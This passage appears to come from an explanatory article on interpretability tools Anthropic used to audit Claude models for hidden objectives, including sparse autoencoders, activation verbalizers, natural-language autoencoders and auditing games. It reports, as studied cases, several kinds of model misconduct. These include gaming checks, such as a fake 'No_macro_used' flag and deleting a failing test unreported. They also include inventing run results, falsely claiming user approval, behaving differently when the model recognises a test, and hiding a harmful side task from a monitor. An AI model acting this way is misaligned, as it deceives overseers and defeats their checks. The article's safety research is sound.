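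The comparison is rough. The transcripts came from post-trained models that had already misbehaved, so the sample over-represents situations in which such models go wrong. A pretrained model also has no natural way to behave in the middle of a coding session, and may simply continue any bad conduct hinted at in the transcript.

The SAE was little help in explaining the changes. A feature often affected behaviour differently at different stages of post-training, so a rise in its activation had no fixed meaning. The researchers also found no clear correlation between how strongly a feature steered the model and how much its activation changed during post-training.

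Comparing a model before and after training worked well for Wang and colleagues when the fine-tuning was brief and narrow. The method may be less reliable for production models, whose post-training is much longer. Features can change their role during that time, so a goal that appeared along the way might not stand out in a ranking of features.

The researchers also used a much simpler method, searching the training data for exact matches to commands or distinctive phrases from a bad transcript. In some cases they found examples that had rewarded very similar behaviour. They concluded that such examples explained at least some of the changes better than a general change inside the model did. The Haiku organism's chocolate soup is a similar case, since the most direct path in its graph was a trained habit about recipes.

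Outside auditors usually lack the access needed to search training data. The search also requires a known behaviour with a recognisable phrase. If a model generalised a goal from many unrelated examples, no single phrase would lead auditors to that goal.

### A missing feature for the grader

The failure most relevant to hidden objectives occurred in two cases where Mythos Preview seemed to be thinking about how it would be graded but never wrote that it was. In one, a user told it to complete a task without macros or scripts. It used macros anyway and added an unused variable at the top, "No_macro_used", set to "True". The activation verbalizer described this as a trick to mislead a checker.

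In the other case, the model was told to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test's file and didn't mention this in its report. On about 10% of tokens, the verbalizer's descriptions referred to grading, including a worry about being penalised for the deletion. The SAE showed features for knowingly breaking rules and for illegal or harmful actions, but none for awareness of a grader.

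Anthropic was inclined to trust the verbalizer because grading came up so often in its output, and thought the SAE might be too small to have learned a feature for it. If so, a production model had a version of the best-known hidden objective, a concern with pleasing the grader, and the SAE had no feature for it. The CLT for the Haiku organism had such a feature after training on documents that described the goal.

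There are other explanations. The concept could be spread over several features or be clearer at another layer. The verbalizer might also have inferred it from the instructions for the second task, which said that most of the reward came from making the tests pass. The researchers didn't test whether thinking about a grader affected what the model did, so it could have been a passing thought rather than a hidden objective, which has to shape behaviour.

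### Behaviour when the model recognises a test

A model that recognises an audit could behave well for as long as the audit lasts. Anthropic checked its automated behavioural audits for signs that the model knew it was being tested but didn't say so, after removing scenarios that mentioned testing. The verbalizer or the model's own words showed awareness of being tested in 7.6% of turns, and in most of those the model didn't mention it. In about 2,700 turns of ordinary coding work by staff, the verbalizer found this awareness in only seven.

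The researchers also trained a probe on texts that described a situation as a test and texts that didn't. The probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer. Without a known answer to check against, the researchers couldn't tell which was right, so they gave most weight to transcripts that both had flagged.

The researchers then tried to remove the model's awareness of being tested. They built three vectors by contrasting prompts about being tested, being monitored and behaving differently when watched, and subtracted each one while an early version of the model went through the audits. Misbehaviour increased moderately, mostly because the model became more willing to help users with harmful requests. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Even with this steering, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 did without it.

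If Mythos Preview had been hiding a malicious goal only because it recognised the tests, this experiment might have exposed the goal. It exposed none, which is mildly reassuring. But the steering was weak enough to keep the model's output normal, so it may have left some awareness of being tested. A goal that waits for a particular trigger would also have stayed hidden.

### Tests in which the secret was known

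The white-box section of the Mythos Preview card does not describe any test in which researchers implanted a goal, so it gives no estimate of how many hidden objectives the SAE would miss. Other parts of the card report tests in which researchers knew what the model was hiding, because they had put it in the prompt.

In the simplest test, researchers gave a model a password and told it never to reveal it, even in its private reasoning. An investigator model then made 50 separate attempts per model to extract the password. No model was very good at keeping the secret in long conversations. *Section 4b* reports that Mythos Preview had still not revealed it after 100 turns in about 15% of the conversations, and that Opus 4.6 did better.

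A second test, SHADE-Arena, gives the model a long ordinary task and a harmful side task to complete without being noticed. When a monitor could see its reasoning, Mythos Preview succeeded more often than any earlier Claude model, about 4 to 5% of the time, and was better at keeping the side task out of its written reasoning. Partly because of these tests, Anthropic was moderately confident that Mythos Preview couldn't have concealed a coherent hidden goal throughout the alignment assessment.

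A model given a secret in its prompt has to keep reading the secret while trying not to mention it, which Anthropic says may be unrealistically hard. A goal learned in training might not require that effort. The model could also have performed badly on purpose, and the researchers hadn't fine-tuned it to bring out its full ability.

These tests would still be a low-effort way to evaluate the SAE. In SHADE-Arena, the researchers know which transcripts contain a side task and could compare them with transcripts of the same main task alone. They could choose the features and thresholds in advance, then count how many side tasks the features caught and how many harmless transcripts they flagged. A feature might activate just because the harmful instruction is in the prompt, so some of the harmless transcripts should contain similar instructions that the model is told to ignore.

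The next step would be to train goals into copies of a production model. Anthropic's 2026 blind sabotage game has a suitable design, but some teams would have to work without the SAE to measure what it contributes. The game also had only three saboteurs, which is too few to estimate a miss rate.

### From features to descriptions in words

Anthropic's white-box methods have changed from one model to the next. The 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* compared the model's internal representations at different stages of training and examined the effects of suppressing evaluation awareness. For Opus 4.6, in early 2026, the company used attribution graphs and an early activation verbalizer. The main methods listed for Mythos Preview include the SAE and estimates of how much its features contributed to an output, but no CLT or attribution graph.

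Later models come in two versions. Fable is for general use, and Mythos is the same model with fewer restrictions for approved users. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, from June 2026, mentions interpretability analyses in connection with the model's occasional reckless actions. By the time of Claude Opus 5, in July, Anthropic was using an AI investigator equipped with an NLA to read transcripts. It used the same approach for Fable 5.1 in September. The white-box section of that model's card doesn't mention SAEs or attribution graphs, though the company may still use them internally.

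| Model | White-box methods described |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Comparison of internals during training, probes, suppression of evaluation awareness |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | Attribution graphs, activation verbalizer, suppression of evaluation awareness |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | SAE, activation verbalizer, emotion and persona vectors, steering |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | AI investigator with an NLA |
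| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | AI investigator with an NLA |

For Fable 5.1, the investigator looked for places where the model's internal state differed from what it had written or went beyond what its behaviour showed. Claude grouped the findings and people reviewed the groups. In one coding session, the model could not run code but reported that its second strategy won decisively "in my runs". The NLA's descriptions at that point indicated that the model had run nothing and was inventing the result. In another example, the model gave good support to a user who had become dependent on it, while the NLA repeatedly described the conversation as a graded exercise.

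Other groups included leaving out a caveat the model considered important and falsely claiming that a user had approved an action. Anthropic said these problems resembled those of earlier models and didn't indicate significant misalignment.

However, the investigator read transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged as concerning, so it would probably miss a hidden objective that hadn't yet produced suspicious behaviour. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic had sampled training transcripts and used the features to flag them. In principle, this method could have caught a hidden objective even in a transcript where nothing looked suspicious.

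Compute may be one reason for the difference, since running an NLA on every token of every transcript is impractical. Monitoring 50 SAE features takes only 50 dot products per token, provided that each feature has its own threshold. The two methods would work well together, with features used to choose transcripts and an NLA run only on the chosen passages. This combination wouldn't help with a concept that has no feature, such as awareness of the grader in Mythos Preview.

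Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and its system card also has a white-box section, which Mowshowitz (2026) covers in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Investigators will therefore learn less from these models' text about what they compute, and will have to rely more on activations.

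### Full decomposition or practical tools

For years, the field's main ambition was to break a model down completely into understandable parts and explain how they work together. Two of the leading teams have now moved away from that goal. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well. The team wanted to choose problems where its skills gave it an advantage, and to measure progress by experiment.

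Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5 helped shape this decision, and Nanda described that work in a talk as a template for the new approach. The researchers wanted to know whether this production model behaved well because it recognised the test. They could investigate this by finding a relevant direction and suppressing it, without first explaining the rest of the model.

A year later, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic. The team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with some basic research on how models think and generalise. Its two main practical aims are to detect misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and to find the causes of past incidents. Recent incidents have included attacks by Claude and other AI systems on real people and computer systems. Investigators needed to know what the model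 was "thinking" when it acted and what in its situation had led to the action.

Both teams can now judge a method by whether it answers a question better than the alternatives. This is a fair test for SAEs, which often lost to simple probes when researchers knew what they were looking for. Auditing games suit this test because an implanted goal gives a clear measure of success. But judging methods this way could lead researchers to neglect goals that nobody has thought to test for, because there is no score for finding them.

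The best argument for continuing to pursue complete decomposition is that an auditor would need a nearly complete account of what shapes a model's behaviour to show that it has no hidden objectives. A tool that answers selected questions can be enough to show that a model has a particular hidden objective.

Sparse autoencoders are still far from completely decomposing the largest production models. Templeton and colleagues estimated that finding all the features of Claude 3 Sonnet would take much more compute than training the model did, and models have grown more capable since. Supporters can reply that more efficient training and automated labelling may make complete decomposition more practical, especially as AI systems take over more of the research.

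The teams are still working on dictionaries. Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates* describes turn-averaged SAEs, which summarise a whole turn of a conversation instead of a single token. This could leave an auditor with fewer activations to read, though averaging might dilute the signal from a goal that is active on only a few tokens.

Other new methods don't use a dictionary. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) for October presents the J++ lens, an improved version of the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in a model's later activations changes when each number in an earlier activation changes slightly. Researchers average these tables over many tokens to get one matrix per layer, which they can use to translate an activation into words. The new version groups similar activations, calculates an average for each group and mostly discards the groups that give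 poor readings. In Anthropic's tests, it was better than the original at revealing intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

The lens has no dictionary size to choose, so a rare concept doesn't need a feature of its own. However, it produces only individual tokens, and a goal such as exploiting a reward model's errors may not correspond to any single token. An auditor who saw "score" or "grader" would still have to work out what the model was trying to do.
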